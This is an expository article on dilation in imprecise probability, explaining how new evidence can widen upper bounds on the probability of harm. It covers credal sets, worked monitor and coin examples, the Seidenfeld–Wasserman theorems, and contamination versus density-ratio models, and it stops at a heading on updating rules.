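# Dilation: how new evidence can widen every bound on the probability of harm

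## What does it mean for a bound on the probability of harm to dilate?

Dilation can occur when someone describes uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set gives an event a range of probabilities, from a smallest value to a largest, and new evidence usually shifts that range. In dilation, the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. For example, an engineer may know before a test that the probability of an accident is 1%, but know afterwards only that it lies between 0 and 2%. The engineer can foresee this before running the test, because either result would have the same effect. Dilation belongs to the theory of imprecise probability, the branch of statistics and philosophy that studies probabilities known only to within limits. It matters for safety because a safety argument may depend on the upper limit, which dilation can raise whether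 the evidence is favorable or unfavorable.

### Credal sets and the harm bound

The technical name for such a set of distributions is a credal set. Write K for it. Authors usually take K to be closed and convex: closed means that K includes its own boundary, and convex means that if two distributions belong to K, so does every weighted average of the two. The lower probability L and the upper probability U of an event A are the extremes within the set:

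L(A) = the smallest value of p(A) over all distributions p in K

U(A) = the largest value of p(A) over all distributions p in K

Each function determines the other, because U(A) = 1 − L(not A). When K contains just one distribution, L and U are equal and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

For a specified harm A, the harm bound U(A) is the largest probability of A over all the distributions compatible with the evidence. A certificate is a statement that this bound is below some threshold. Developers seldom have evidence that singles out one distribution, so any single estimate of the probability of harm would rest partly on assumptions that no test supports. The harm bound is safe to quote because the probability of harm is no higher than U(A), whichever of these distributions is correct.

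Evidence enters through a partition, which is a list of possible results of an observation, exactly one of which will occur. A two-colour warning light gives the partition {green, red}. For a single distribution, Bayes' rule supplies the probability of A after a result B: p(A | B) = p(A and B) / p(B). The generalized Bayes rule applies this formula to every member of K and keeps the extremes:

L(A | B) = the smallest value of p(A and B) / p(B) over all p in K

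U(A | B) = the largest value of p(A and B) / p(B) over all p in K

The formulas apply only if every member of K gives B a positive probability. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) describes this rule as one of the most widely used for updating sets of probabilities, and as notable for dilation. Other rules can produce different intervals from the same credal set.

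### The monitor example

Suppose that a system causes harm with probability exactly 1%, and that its monitor shows green or red with probability exactly 50% each. The two figures come from separate logs, one of harmful runs and one of colours, and nobody has matched them. The monitor might show red on every harmful run, show green on every harmful run, or show colours unrelated to harm.

Two such figures still limit how often harm and green can occur together. The overlap of two events cannot exceed the smaller of them, and if their probabilities add up to more than 100% they must overlap by at least the excess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the general form:

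max{0, p(X) + p(Y) − 1} ≤ p(X and Y) ≤ min{p(X), p(Y)}

With 1% for harm and 50% for green, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1%. So the joint probability of harm and green, call it x, can be anything from 0 to 1%. Once x has a value, the totals determine the rest of the distribution:

| | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | x | 1% − x | 1% |
| No harm | 50% − x | 49% + x | 99% |
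| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The credal set contains one such table for each value of x. These tables form a line segment from x = 0 to x = 1%, so the set is closed and convex. Every table has the same top-right entry, so L(harm) and U(harm) are both exactly 1%.

Now the monitor shows green. Conditioning each table on green means dividing the harm entry in the green column by that column's total:

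p(harm | green) = x / 50% = 2x

As x runs from 0 to 1%, this runs from 0 to 2%. Had the monitor shown red, the calculation would have been

p(harm | red) = (1% − x) / 50% = 2% − 2x

which runs over the same interval in the opposite direction. The harm bound therefore goes from 1% to 2% on green, and from 1% to 2% on red.

Counting runs helps explain the result. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 end in harm and 5,000 show green. The records are consistent with all 100 harmful runs being green, in which case a green run is harmful with probability 100 in 5,000, or 2%. They are also consistent with all 100 being among the 5,000 red runs, in which case a green run is never harmful.

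Suppose a certificate has a threshold of 1.25%. Before anyone looks at the monitor, the harm bound is 1%, so the certificate holds. It fails whether the monitor then shows green or red, so the operator could have predicted the failure before switching the display on.

### The worst cases cannot occur together

It is tempting to conclude that if the bound is going to be 2% in any event, then the probability of harm might as well be 2% now. That does not follow. A 2% probability after green and a 2% probability after red come from opposite ends of the credal set, and no single distribution supplies both:

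| x | Harm given green | Harm given red | Average over the two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.25% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.75% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 2% | 0 | 1% |

In every row the two conditional probabilities add up to 2%, so when one reaches its maximum of 2%, the other is zero. They can't both exceed the 1.25% threshold for any value of x, because they would then add up to more than 2.5%. When x is between 0.375% and 0.625%, neither exceeds the threshold.

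The last column illustrates the general fact that the average of the worst cases can exceed the worst case of the average. Each reading has probability 50%, and the two conditional probabilities sum to 2%, so they average to the original 1%. The two bounds are each 2%, so their average is also 2%. The results differ because the average of the worst cases uses one distribution for green and another for red, while the worst case of the average has to use the same distribution for both.

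Gong and Meng find a mistake of this kind behind a famous puzzle, the three prisoners. One of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, is chosen at random for parole, so each has a 1/3 chance of living. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard answers truthfully. If B or C is to live, the guard must name the other. The guard has a choice only if A is to live, and nobody knows how he chooses. Let δ be the probability that he names B in that case. By Bayes' rule, A's chance of living after hearing "B" is δ/(1 + δ), which ranges from 0 to 1/2. By symmetry, the range after "C" is also 0 to 1/2, so A's chance dilates from 1/3 to this range whatever the guard says.

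A chance of 1/2 after "B" requires a guard who always names B when he can (δ = 1), while a chance of 1/2 after "C" requires one who always names C when he can (δ = 0). Gong and Meng therefore call it a logical fallacy for A to reason that his chance rises to 1/2 either way. With δ = 1 the guard says "B" with probability 2/3, and A's average chance is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, as before. This average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is the same for every δ, but the sum of the two conditional probabilities is not, since the probability of each answer depends on δ.

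The 2% in the monitor example is still a correct upper bound. An operator who has seen green and knows nothing about how the monitor relates to harm cannot rule out that green runs are the dangerous ones. But the arithmetic shows that the two bounds cannot both describe the same situation.

The uncertainty that appears when a bound dilates was there before the evidence arrived. Constantinos Goutis made this point in his discussion of *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994), in an account he called nonrigorous. He attributed dilation to imprecision in the joint probability of the event and the evidence. One can know little about this joint probability and still know the probability of the event exactly, so someone who looks only at the event does not see the imprecision until the evidence arrives. Goutis wrote that dilation "does not introduce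 any new uncertainty, but it helps revealing it."

A panel of experts behaves in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of people who each hold a precise probability, agree about one proposition and disagree about a second that determines what the evidence means. In the monitor example, every expert puts harm at 1%, but one trusts the monitor and another thinks its wires are crossed. After a green reading, the first expert says 0 and the second says 2%. After a red reading, the first says 2% and the second says 0. Either reading widens the panel's range, though no expert has done anything unreasonable. The range is the same after both readings, but each expert's position within it is different.

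### Dilation, strict dilation and a single bad result

With the example in hand, the definition is short. A partition dilates an event A when, for every result B in the partition, the interval from L(A | B) to U(A | B) strictly contains the interval from L(A) to U(A), which is to say that it contains the earlier interval and is larger. Dilation is strict when both ends move outward every time:

L(A | B) < L(A) ≤ U(A) < U(A | B) for every B in the partition

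The monitor strictly dilates harm, since 0 < 1% < 2% on either colour. Usage varies a little, and Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, reserve "dilation" for the strict kind and have separate names for weaker ones.

The difference between the two kinds matters for a certificate because a certificate depends only on the upper end. Suppose engineers establish that the monitor is not wired backwards, meaning that red is at least as probable in a harmful run as in a harmless one. That removes every distribution with x above 0.5%. The interval is now 0 to 1% after green and 1% to 2% after red. Both contain the single point 1% and are wider than it, so dilation still occurs, but it is no longer strict. Gong and Meng's weaker definition lets only one of the two ends stay where it was, so it would exclude this borderline case. The certificate at 1.25% still holds after a green reading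 and fails after a red one, as most people would expect with a warning light.

Dilation requires every possible result to widen the interval, so one surprising result that widens it is not enough. For example, suppose a self-test reports a fault one time in ten. If it reports no fault, the probability of harm is exactly 0.5%. If it reports a fault, the engineers know only that the probability is between 0.5% and 5.5%. Before the self-test, the probability of harm is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.5%, and at most 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. A fault report widens this interval and breaks the certificate, but the other result, which occurs nine times in ten, shrinks it to a point. This isn't paradoxical, since bad news often leaves people less certain. Dilation is stranger because none of the possible results is reassuring.

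A single precise distribution can never dilate. The trivial reason is that conditioning one distribution gives one number, and one number cannot strictly contain another. There is also a more instructive reason, which comes from the law of total probability. For a partition B₁, …, Bₙ,

p(A) = p(B₁) p(A | B₁) + … + p(Bₙ) p(A | Bₙ)

The probability before the evidence is a weighted average of the probabilities after it. An average cannot lie below all the numbers that go into it, so if one result raises the probability of A, some other result must lower it. For evidence with two possible results, Gong and Meng state that B raises the probability of A if and only if "not B" lowers it. Someone who works with one distribution therefore cannot be certain in advance that the evidence will raise the probability of A.

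Every member of a credal set obeys the averaging law, but the harm bound may not, because it can come from one member before the evidence and from a different member after each result. In the monitor example, the bound comes from the distribution with x = 1% after green and from the distribution with x = 0 after red. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the harm bound can rise after every result, but it cannot fall after every result, because the distribution that gives harm its largest probability beforehand must, by the averaging law, give harm at least as large a probability after at least one of the results.

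### Walley's two coins

The standard example of dilation appears in Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Someone tosses a fair coin twice. Each toss by itself has probability 1/2 of landing heads, but the second may depend on the first, and nobody knows in which direction or how strongly.

Pedersen and Wheeler calculate how learning the result of the second toss changes the probability that the first landed heads. The probability of two heads can be anything from 0, if the second toss always lands opposite to the first, to 1/2, if it always matches. If the second toss lands heads, the probability that the first did too is the probability of two heads divided by 1/2, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. The same reasoning gives the same interval if the second toss lands tails, so either result turns a probability of exactly 1/2 into total ignorance.

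The monitor example has the same construction, with harm in place of the first toss, but the effect is smaller. An event with probability 1/2 can account for all of a result that occurs 50% of the time, whereas harm with probability 1% can account for at most a fiftieth of it. The bounds on a rare harm therefore do not dilate to complete ignorance when each reading is common. The upper bound can still double, which is enough to exceed a certificate's margin of a quarter.

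Gong and Meng replace the coins with a clinical trial, a setting familiar to statisticians. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter the trial. One of them, chosen at random, will receive treatment I, and the other will receive treatment II. Before the assignment, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is 1/2, because the situation is symmetric. Once the assignment is known, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody knows which treatment is better. The 1/2 came from the randomization and reflected no knowledge about the treatments. Likewise, a figure of exactly 1% for the probability of harm may come from knowing the system well or from averaging over cases that nobody has learned to tell apart, and it is worth asking which.

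### Early history

The history of dilation begins in 1967, when the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that looking at free evidence before making a decision helps in expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* notes that Good was also an early advocate of the view that most subjective probabilities can only be placed within an interval of values. Pedersen and Wheeler build their account around the tension between these two ideas. The proof, which seems to rule out dilation, assumes a single precise distribution. When probabilities are intervals, free evidence may leave everyone less certain than before.

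The philosophers Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld pointed this out to Good with an example. It mattered to Levi because he regarded a credal set as a belief in its own right, not a placeholder for a number still to be found. He held that declining to state a definite probability can be a clear-headed judgement that the evidence does not warrant one. Good replied in a 1974 note, "A little learning can be dangerous". Pedersen and Wheeler, following historical remarks by Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman, treat the exchange as the earliest observation of dilation and Good's note as its first published record.

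Statisticians also came across the effect in applied work. Wasserman and Seidenfeld cite Michael Lavine, whose 1987 doctoral thesis noted dilation in predictions from an exponential distribution, and Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann, who encountered it in an expert system and suggested not gathering the information that caused it. Walley's 1991 book then gave the field its standard example and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, popularized the field's name, "imprecise probability".

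In 1993, Seidenfeld and Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation, trying to characterize the credal sets prone to it. They extended the work with Timothy Herron in papers of 1994 and 1997. A credal set may dilate some events but not the ones anybody cares about, and in their 1994 review Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects the events of interest. They advised statisticians who work with sets of distributions not to worry about dilation for now, but not to dismiss it either.

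## When does new evidence dilate a bound, and by how much?

Whether a result raises the harm bound depends on how the distributions in the credal set relate that result to harm. If green makes harm less probable under every distribution in the set, a green reading cannot raise the bound. The bound can rise on both green and red only if one distribution makes harm more probable given green and a different one makes it more probable given red. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) developed this idea into general conditions for dilation.

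The conditions use a ratio that compares the probability of an event A after a result B with its probability before:

S(A, B) = p(A and B) / (p(A) × p(B)) = p(A | B) / p(A)

Each distribution p has its own value of S. Under p, B raises the probability of A if S is above 1, lowers it if S is below 1, and is independent of A if S equals 1. In the monitor example, the probability of harm given green is 2x and the probability of harm is 1%, so S runs from 0 (when x = 0) to 2 (when x = 1%) and equals 1 when x = 0.5%.

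### Evidence that could point either way

Theorem 2.1 of the 1993 paper gives a necessary condition for dilation when K is closed and convex and every distribution in K gives every result a positive probability. If a partition dilates A, then for each result B, the set K contains a distribution under which A and B are independent. If there are only two results, the same distribution works for both, because an event that is independent of one is also independent of the other.

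To prove this, let p₁ be the distribution in K that gives A its largest probability after B. Because of dilation, p₁(A | B) = U(A | B) ≥ U(A) ≥ p₁(A), so under p₁, B either raises the probability of A or leaves it unchanged. Let p₀ be the distribution in K that gives A its smallest probability after B. By the same reasoning, under p₀, B either lowers the probability of A or leaves it unchanged. As we mix the two, gradually moving the weight from p₀ to p₁, the quantity p(A and B) − p(A)p(B) changes continuously from a value at or below zero to one at or above zero. It therefore equals zero at some mixture, and A and B are independent under that mixture. The mixture belongs to K because K is convex.

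A set of tables that is not convex can produce dilation without containing a table in which harm and green are independent. In the monitor example, a set containing only the two extreme tables, x = 0 and x = 1%, dilates the probability of harm from 1% to the range 0 to 2%, although harm and green are dependent in both tables. Adding the mixtures of these two tables makes the set convex and brings in the independent table, x = 0.5%.

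Engineers will find the theorem most useful for ruling out dilation, which they can do by ruling out independence between harm and a two-colour monitor. The presence of an independent distribution does not guarantee dilation, but Theorem 2.3 gives a condition that does. Suppose that for every result B, K contains a distribution that attains L(A) and under which B lowers the probability of A, and also a distribution that attains U(A) and under which B raises it. Then the partition strictly dilates A, because each result moves the first distribution's probability for A below L(A) and the second's above U(A). Pedersen and Wheeler point out that this theorem holds even for sets that are neither closed nor convex.

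The two theorems leave some cases undecided, but none when the earlier probability of A is exact. Every distribution in K then attains both L(A) and U(A), so strict dilation occurs if and only if, for each result, K contains one distribution under which the result raises the probability of A and another under which it lowers it. The monitor example meets this condition for every x on either side of 0.5%.

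### Direction alone is not enough

When the earlier probability of A is itself an interval, both the strength and the direction of the dependence matter. Wasserman and Seidenfeld illustrate this with the set of all mixtures of two distributions. Suppose the two distributions belong to two experts. The first puts harm at 0.9% and regards green as evidence against harm, while the second puts harm at 1.1% and regards green as evidence for it. Both put green at 50%. Let γ be the amount by which each expert's probability of harm and green together differs from its value under independence, with the first expert's probability below that value and the second's above it.

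After green, the interval runs from 0.9% − 2γ to 1.1% + 2γ, which is always wider than before. After red, one expert's probability rises to 0.9% + 2γ and the other's falls to 1.1% − 2γ. At γ = 0.05% both equal 1%, so red removes all the imprecision. Above that they cross, and the new interval contains the old one only when γ exceeds 0.1%. In general, Wasserman and Seidenfeld find that dilation requires the uncertainty about the dependence to be large relative to the uncertainty about the event.

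Pedersen and Wheeler looked for a single condition that would cover every case. In their 2014 paper they claimed that dilation occurs exactly when two things hold for each result B: B counts against A under every distribution that comes close to attaining L(A | B), and B favours A under every distribution that comes close to attaining U(A | B). Dilation does imply this condition. The converse is false, as Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed with all the mixtures of two distributions on four outcomes:

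| | A and B | A without B | B without A | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 3/24 | 12/24 | 8/24 | 1/24 |
| P₁ | 5/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 17/24 |

Before the evidence, the probability of A lies between 1/4 (under P₁) and 5/8 (under P₀). After "not B" it lies in a much wider interval, between 1/18 and 12/13. After B it lies between 3/11 (under P₀) and 5/6 (under P₁). Near each of the four extremes after the evidence, the dependence has the direction that Pedersen and Wheeler require. But there is no dilation, because 3/11 is larger than 1/4 and so the interval after B does not contain the earlier one.

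P₀ gives A the lowest probability after B, but also the highest before it, 5/8. Under P₀, B lowers the probability of A, but not below 1/4. That would require the ratio S to be below 0.4, and it is 24/55, or about 0.44. Nielsen and Stewart trace the error to a step in the proof that needs a distribution whose probability for A *given B* is close to the bound. Pedersen and Wheeler instead supply one whose probability for A *before the evidence* is close to it.

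Pedersen and Wheeler replied in correspondence that their theorem should have specified how close the distributions must be, as their 2015 version does. Nielsen and Stewart show that the same example is also a counterexample to the 2015 version. Pedersen and Wheeler had built a numerical measure of dilation on their condition, and in this example the measure is positive although no dilation occurs. The example does not affect Theorems 2.1 and 2.3, or an exact condition that Wasserman and Seidenfeld gave in 1994 for two-result partitions. That condition compares S with the ratio of the earlier bound to the distribution's own probability for A.

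Ruling out dilation is not always enough to protect an upper bound, which matters to anyone who relies on a certificate. In the counterexample, the upper bound on A rises from 0.625 to about 0.83 after B and to about 0.92 after "not B". If A were a harm, the bound would get worse whichever result came in, even though this does not meet the definition of dilation.

### A test on likelihoods

Engineers seldom write down a set of joint distributions. More often they have an estimate of how common harm is and a range for how the monitor behaves in harmful and harmless runs. The conditions above translate easily into these terms. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after green equal the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

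p(green | harm) / p(green | no harm)

Green therefore raises the probability of harm when this ratio exceeds 1 and lowers it when the ratio is below 1. With an exact prior probability of harm, a partition strictly dilates harm if and only if, for every result, the possible likelihood ratios include values both above and below 1. For a two-colour monitor, we need to check only green, because whenever the ratio for green is above 1, the ratio for red is below 1, and vice versa.

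Suppose that harm has probability 1% and that harmless runs show green half the time. Tests on harmful runs show only that green appears in somewhere between 40% and 60% of them. At 60%, the probability of harm after green is

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.006 / 0.501 ≈ 1.20%

and at 40% it is about 0.80%. Red appears in the remaining 40% to 60% of harmful runs, so it gives the same interval. Either reading dilates the bound from 1% to about 1.20%.

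Now suppose instead that green appears in 60% to 90% of harmful runs. With this wider range, the engineers know less about the monitor in one sense, but they do know that green is the warning sign. After green, the probability of harm lies between about 1.20% and 1.79%, and after red it lies between about 0.20% and 0.80%. Both intervals are wider than the single point 1%, but neither contains it, so there is no dilation.

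| Green readings among harmful runs | Harm after green | Harm after red | Dilation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 0.80% to 1.20% | 0.80% to 1.20% | Yes |
| 60% to 90% | 1.20% to 1.79% | 0.20% to 0.80% | No |

Dilation is different from certificate failure, as the table also shows. With a threshold of 1.25%, the certificate holds on both readings of the dilating monitor, while the other monitor breaks it on green and strengthens it on red. With a margin of a quarter, the certificate holds for any likelihood ratio up to about 1.253. For the dilating monitor, the range for harmful runs could therefore extend from about 37.4% to 62.6% before the certificate failed.

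The same test works when the prior is also imprecise, provided that any prior in its range can be paired with any likelihoods in their ranges. The highest odds after a result are then the highest prior odds times the highest likelihood ratio, so they rise only if the highest ratio is above 1. Similarly, the lowest odds are the lowest prior odds times the lowest likelihood ratio, so they fall only if the lowest ratio is below 1.

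An imprecise prior therefore cannot cause dilation on its own. If each result has one exact likelihood given harm and one given no harm, its likelihood ratio is a single number. A ratio above 1 moves both ends of the interval up, a ratio below 1 moves both down, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the interval unchanged. For example, suppose the prior probability of harm is between 0.5% and 1.5%, and green appears in exactly 20% of harmful runs and 50% of harmless ones. The interval becomes 0.20% to 0.61% after green and 0.80% to 2.38% after red. The red interval is wider than the prior one, but it has moved upward and no longer includes 0.5%.

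This protection depends on "harm" and "no harm" each having one likelihood. Often each covers situations in which the monitor behaves differently, and the proportions of those situations may be unknown. Wasserman and Seidenfeld analyse such a case. They divide the range of an unknown rate into equal bands, give each band the same fixed probability, and leave open how that probability is spread within the band. The evidence is a single trial that either fails or succeeds.

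With ten bands, each has a prior probability of 10%. For the band of failure rates from 0.4 to 0.5, the interval becomes 7.4% to 10.9% if the trial fails and 9.3% to 13.0% if it succeeds. Both intervals contain the prior 10%, so the band dilates. The band from 0.5 to 0.6 also dilates, by symmetry. The other eight do not, because a failure clearly lowers the probability of low rates and raises the probability of high ones. As the bands become narrower, the range of rates subject to dilation shrinks towards zero. Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that likelihoods mitigate dilation, but they leave open how often it still occurs.

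### How large the effect can be

The most severe dilation comes from knowing nothing about the dependence at all. Let harm have exact probability p and let a result have exact probability q. Harm and the result can occur together with probability at most min(p, q), so conditioning on the result gives

U(harm | result) = min(1, p/q)

The lower bound falls to zero whenever q is at most 1 − p. In the monitor example, where p is 1% and q is 50%, the formula gives the 2% found earlier. With the same p, a result of probability 10% raises the harm bound to 10%, and a result of probability 1% raises it to 100%. A monitor with 100 equally likely readings therefore raises the bound to 100% whichever reading appears.

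This is strange if one expects a more detailed instrument to be more informative. It happens because each of the 100 readings is as rare as harm, so any one of them could occur in all the harmful runs and no others, though this can be true of only one.

A certificate that the probability of harm is below 1.25% still holds after a result only if p/q is below that threshold, which here requires the result to have a probability above 80%. Suppose that a monitor shows green 95% of the time and red otherwise. Green raises the harm bound from 1% to 1.05%, so the certificate holds, but red raises it to 20%, so the certificate fails. The certificate can't hold on both readings of any two-colour monitor, because two probabilities above 80% would add up to more than 100%. If neither colour has a probability above 80%, the certificate fails on both.

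Under the formula, a long series of readings also needs separate treatment, because each particular sequence is very improbable even when each reading in it is common.

### A small amount of contamination

Few analysts are willing to assume complete ignorance about dependence. A common alternative is to start from a reference distribution P and allow for the possibility that it is slightly wrong. An ε-contamination set contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to P and weight ε to any distribution whatever. For an event A that is neither impossible nor certain, the bounds are

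L(A) = (1 − ε)P(A)

U(A) = (1 − ε)P(A) + ε

The upper bound comes from a contaminating distribution that puts all its weight on A, and the lower bound comes from one that puts none there. After a result B, the worst case for A is a contaminating distribution concentrated on A and B together, and the best case is one concentrated on B without A:

U(A | B) = [(1 − ε)P(A and B) + ε] / [(1 − ε)P(B) + ε]

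L(A | B) = (1 − ε)P(A and B) / [(1 − ε)P(B) + ε]

To find out when these bounds move outward, write d for P(A and B) − P(A)P(B), which measures the dependence under the reference distribution. The upper bound rises when

(1 − ε)P(A and B) + ε > [(1 − ε)P(A) + ε] × [(1 − ε)P(B) + ε]

Multiplying out the right side, collecting terms and dividing by 1 − ε reduces this to d > −ε P(not A) P(not B). The lower bound falls when P(A and B) is less than P(A) × [(1 − ε)P(B) + ε], which reduces to d < ε P(A) P(not B). Strict dilation therefore occurs if and only if, for every result B,

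−ε P(not A) P(not B) < d < ε P(A) P(not B)

If A and B are independent under the reference distribution, d is zero and both inequalities hold for any positive ε. So evidence that is irrelevant under the reference distribution always dilates the bound, however small the contamination.

Take a reference probability of harm of 1% and ε = 0.001. The harm bound starts at 0.999 × 1% + 0.1% = 1.099%. Now someone flips a fair coin that, under the reference distribution, has nothing to do with harm. If it lands heads, the harm bound becomes

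(0.999 × 0.005 + 0.001) / (0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001) = 0.005995 / 0.5005 ≈ 1.198%

Tails gives the same figure. The extra 0.1% could belong entirely to harmful runs that show heads, and since only half of all runs show heads, it counts for about twice as much among the heads runs. The lower bound falls only from 0.999% to 0.998%.

For a rare harm, P(A) is small and P(not A) is close to 1, so the condition for the upper bound to rise is much easier to meet than the condition for the lower bound to fall. With these figures and a colour that appears half the time, the harm bound rises on both readings whenever the reference probability of green in a harmful run is between about 45% and 55%. Full dilation occurs only if that probability is between 49.95% and 50.05%, so checking only for dilation would miss most of the cases in which every reading makes the certificate's figure worse.

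If a coin flip cannot affect the system, the contamination set is the wrong model, since it contains distributions in which the coin and harm are strongly linked. When an event and a result are independent under every distribution in a set, conditioning on the result doesn't change the event's probability under any of them, so the bounds don't change. Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation *proper* when the set correctly represents what the modeller knows about how the events are related, and *improper* when it doesn't. The coin produces improper dilation if someone has good reason to treat it as irrelevant to harm, while a monitor whose relation to harm nobody has studied produces proper dilation.

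### Sets that never dilate

A density-ratio set also starts from a reference distribution, but it limits relative errors. A distribution belongs to the set if the relative odds between any two outcomes differ from the reference odds by at most a factor k. The upper bound on A comes from multiplying the reference weight of every outcome in A by k, leaving the other outcomes alone, and rescaling so that the total is 1:

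U(A) = k P(A) / [k P(A) + P(not A)]

With k = 1.1 and a reference probability of 1%, the starting bound is 0.011 / 1.001, or about 1.099%, almost exactly the same as in the contamination example.

The coin flip now leaves it unchanged. After heads, the worst case is still a distribution that makes harmful outcomes 1.1 times as heavy relative to harmless ones, and the formula becomes

U(A | B) = k P(A | B) / [k P(A | B) + P(not A | B)]

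P(harm | heads) is still 1%, so the bound is still about 1.099%. A relative limit doesn't allow a fixed amount of extra probability to be concentrated in one small part of the outcomes.

The same formula shows that no partition can dilate any event under a density-ratio set. The upper bound after B depends only on P(A | B), and it rises only when P(A | B) is larger than P(A). By the law of total probability, P(A | B) cannot be larger than P(A) for every result B. If P(A | B) is never smaller than P(A), it equals P(A) for every result, and neither bound moves.

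The coin also shows how irrelevance differs from independence. It is irrelevant to harm, meaning that neither bound changes after heads or tails. But harm and heads are dependent under some distributions in the density-ratio set, such as those that add weight only to harmful runs with heads. Pedersen and Wheeler emphasize that irrelevance and independence are equivalent for a single distribution but can differ for a set of them. The density-ratio set also confirms that the condition in Theorem 2.1 is not sufficient for dilation. The set includes the reference distribution, under which harm and the coin are independent, but it does not dilate.

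The table below compares the harm bounds after evidence that is irrelevant under the reference distribution. In the column for unknown dependence, the probability of harm is exactly 1% before the evidence, and harm can depend on the evidence in any way.

| Probability of each result | Unknown dependence | ε-contamination, ε = 0.001 | Density ratio, k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1% | 1.099% | 1.099% |
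| 1/2 (a coin) | 2% | 1.198% | 1.099% |
| 1/6 (a die) | 6% | 1.591% | 1.099% |
| 1/10 | 10% | 1.981% | 1.099% |
| 1/100 | 100% | 10.0% | 1.099% |

Under contamination, a die roll or any other irrelevant result with a probability below about 40% is enough to break a certificate at 1.25%. Two analysts who report the same harm bound may therefore report very different bounds after seeing the same irrelevant evidence. Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude more generally that the shape of the set, not its size, determines whether dilation occurs.

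Theorem 4.1 of the 1993 paper, the formal result behind this remark, states that a neighbourhood of the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is immune to dilation if and only if it is a density-ratio set. The theorem applies only if the neighbourhood is convex and closed in a suitable sense, consists of distributions with bounded densities, and contains more than the uniform distribution itself. The neighbourhood must also be symmetric, meaning that if it contains one density, it contains every rearrangement of that density, so that no region of outcomes gets special treatment. Wasserman and Seidenfeld say that all the common neighbourhoods satisfy this last requirement.

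Outside those restrictions, the "only if" half can fail for a particular question. For example, the credal set with an imprecise prior and exact likelihoods does not dilate harm on the monitor's readings, even though it is not a density-ratio set around the uniform distribution. It treats harmful and harmless runs differently because the engineers know something about each. Theorem 4.1 concerns immunity for every event and every partition at once, which is far more than a single certificate needs. Immunity can also be lost when the model is enlarged, since by Theorem 2.4 adding suitable coin flips makes almost any imprecise set dilate some event.

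### Total variation and nearly-linear models

Another popular way to allow for error, known as total variation, is to include every distribution that differs from the reference by at most ε on any event. With ε = 0.001 and a reference probability of 1%, the harm bound starts at 1.1%. After an irrelevant coin flip it rises to 1% + 0.1%/0.5 = 1.2%, because, much as under contamination, the whole error can fall in the half of the runs with that coin result. If all the relevant joint probabilities exceed ε, Wasserman and Seidenfeld's condition for dilation on a two-result partition amounts to the dependence d, ignoring its sign, being smaller than ε times the probability of the rarer result.

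Pelessoni and Vicig (2021), in *Dilation properties of coherent Nearly-Linear models*, bring these cases under one description. In a nearly-linear model, both bounds are straight-line functions of the reference probability, cut off at 0 and 1:

L(A) = b P(A) + a

U(A) = b P(A) + c, where c = 1 − (a + b)

Contamination corresponds to a = 0 and b = 1 − ε, and total variation corresponds to b = 1. When no relevant bound reaches 0 or 1, Pelessoni and Vicig find a simple condition for dilation, in a weak form that allows the bounds to stay still: for every result B,

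L(A) ≤ P(A | not B) ≤ U(A)

For a two-colour monitor to cause dilation, the reference probability of harm must stay inside the original interval whichever colour appears. Evidence too weak to move this probability outside the interval widens the interval, while stronger evidence from at least one colour prevents dilation.

Dilation is easier when the lower bound is zero, because a result that leaves it at zero does not narrow the interval from below. For example, the pari-mutuel model is a nearly-linear model in which the upper bound is the reference probability times 1 + δ. With δ = 0.1 and a reference probability of 1%, the harm interval is 0 to 1.1%. Seeing the result of an irrelevant coin flip widens it to 0 to about 1.22%. Unlike a density-ratio assumption, multiplying every upper probability by 1.1 does not limit the relative odds between outcomes, so it does not give the same protection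 against dilation.

Even without dilation, the interval tends to grow. Pelessoni and Vicig prove that when b is less than 1 and the relevant bounds are strictly between 0 and 1, every result of a partition widens the interval, although its position may shift too. For contamination, the width after a result with reference probability q is

ε / [(1 − ε)q + ε]

whatever the event. That is roughly ε/q when q is much larger than ε, so the most probable result adds the least imprecision. Merging results can therefore limit the widening, but it does not always remove dilation. For a finite partition under contamination, Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that if the original results dilate an event, some way of merging them into just two groups dilates it as well. Splitting results further can also prevent dilation, provided that at least one of the finer results is strong enough evidence about harm.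 In the extreme case, a result that proves that no harm occurred makes the probability of harm exactly zero, which no dilated interval could be.

Contraction, in which no result widens the interval, is rare. It never happens under contamination when the relevant probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and Pelessoni and Vicig find that it occurs in their broader class of coherent models only in special cases with bounds at 0 or 1.

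## How do the updating rules differ, and which of them dilate?

Every interval so far has come from the generalized Bayes rule, which conditions each distribution in the credal set and keeps the smallest and largest results. Statisticians have proposed other rules, some of which give narrower intervals. None of the standard rules removes dilation in the monitor example, where they all give 0 to 2%. In other examples the rules give very different intervals, and the narrower ones depend on assumptions about how the evidence arose.

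### Four rules

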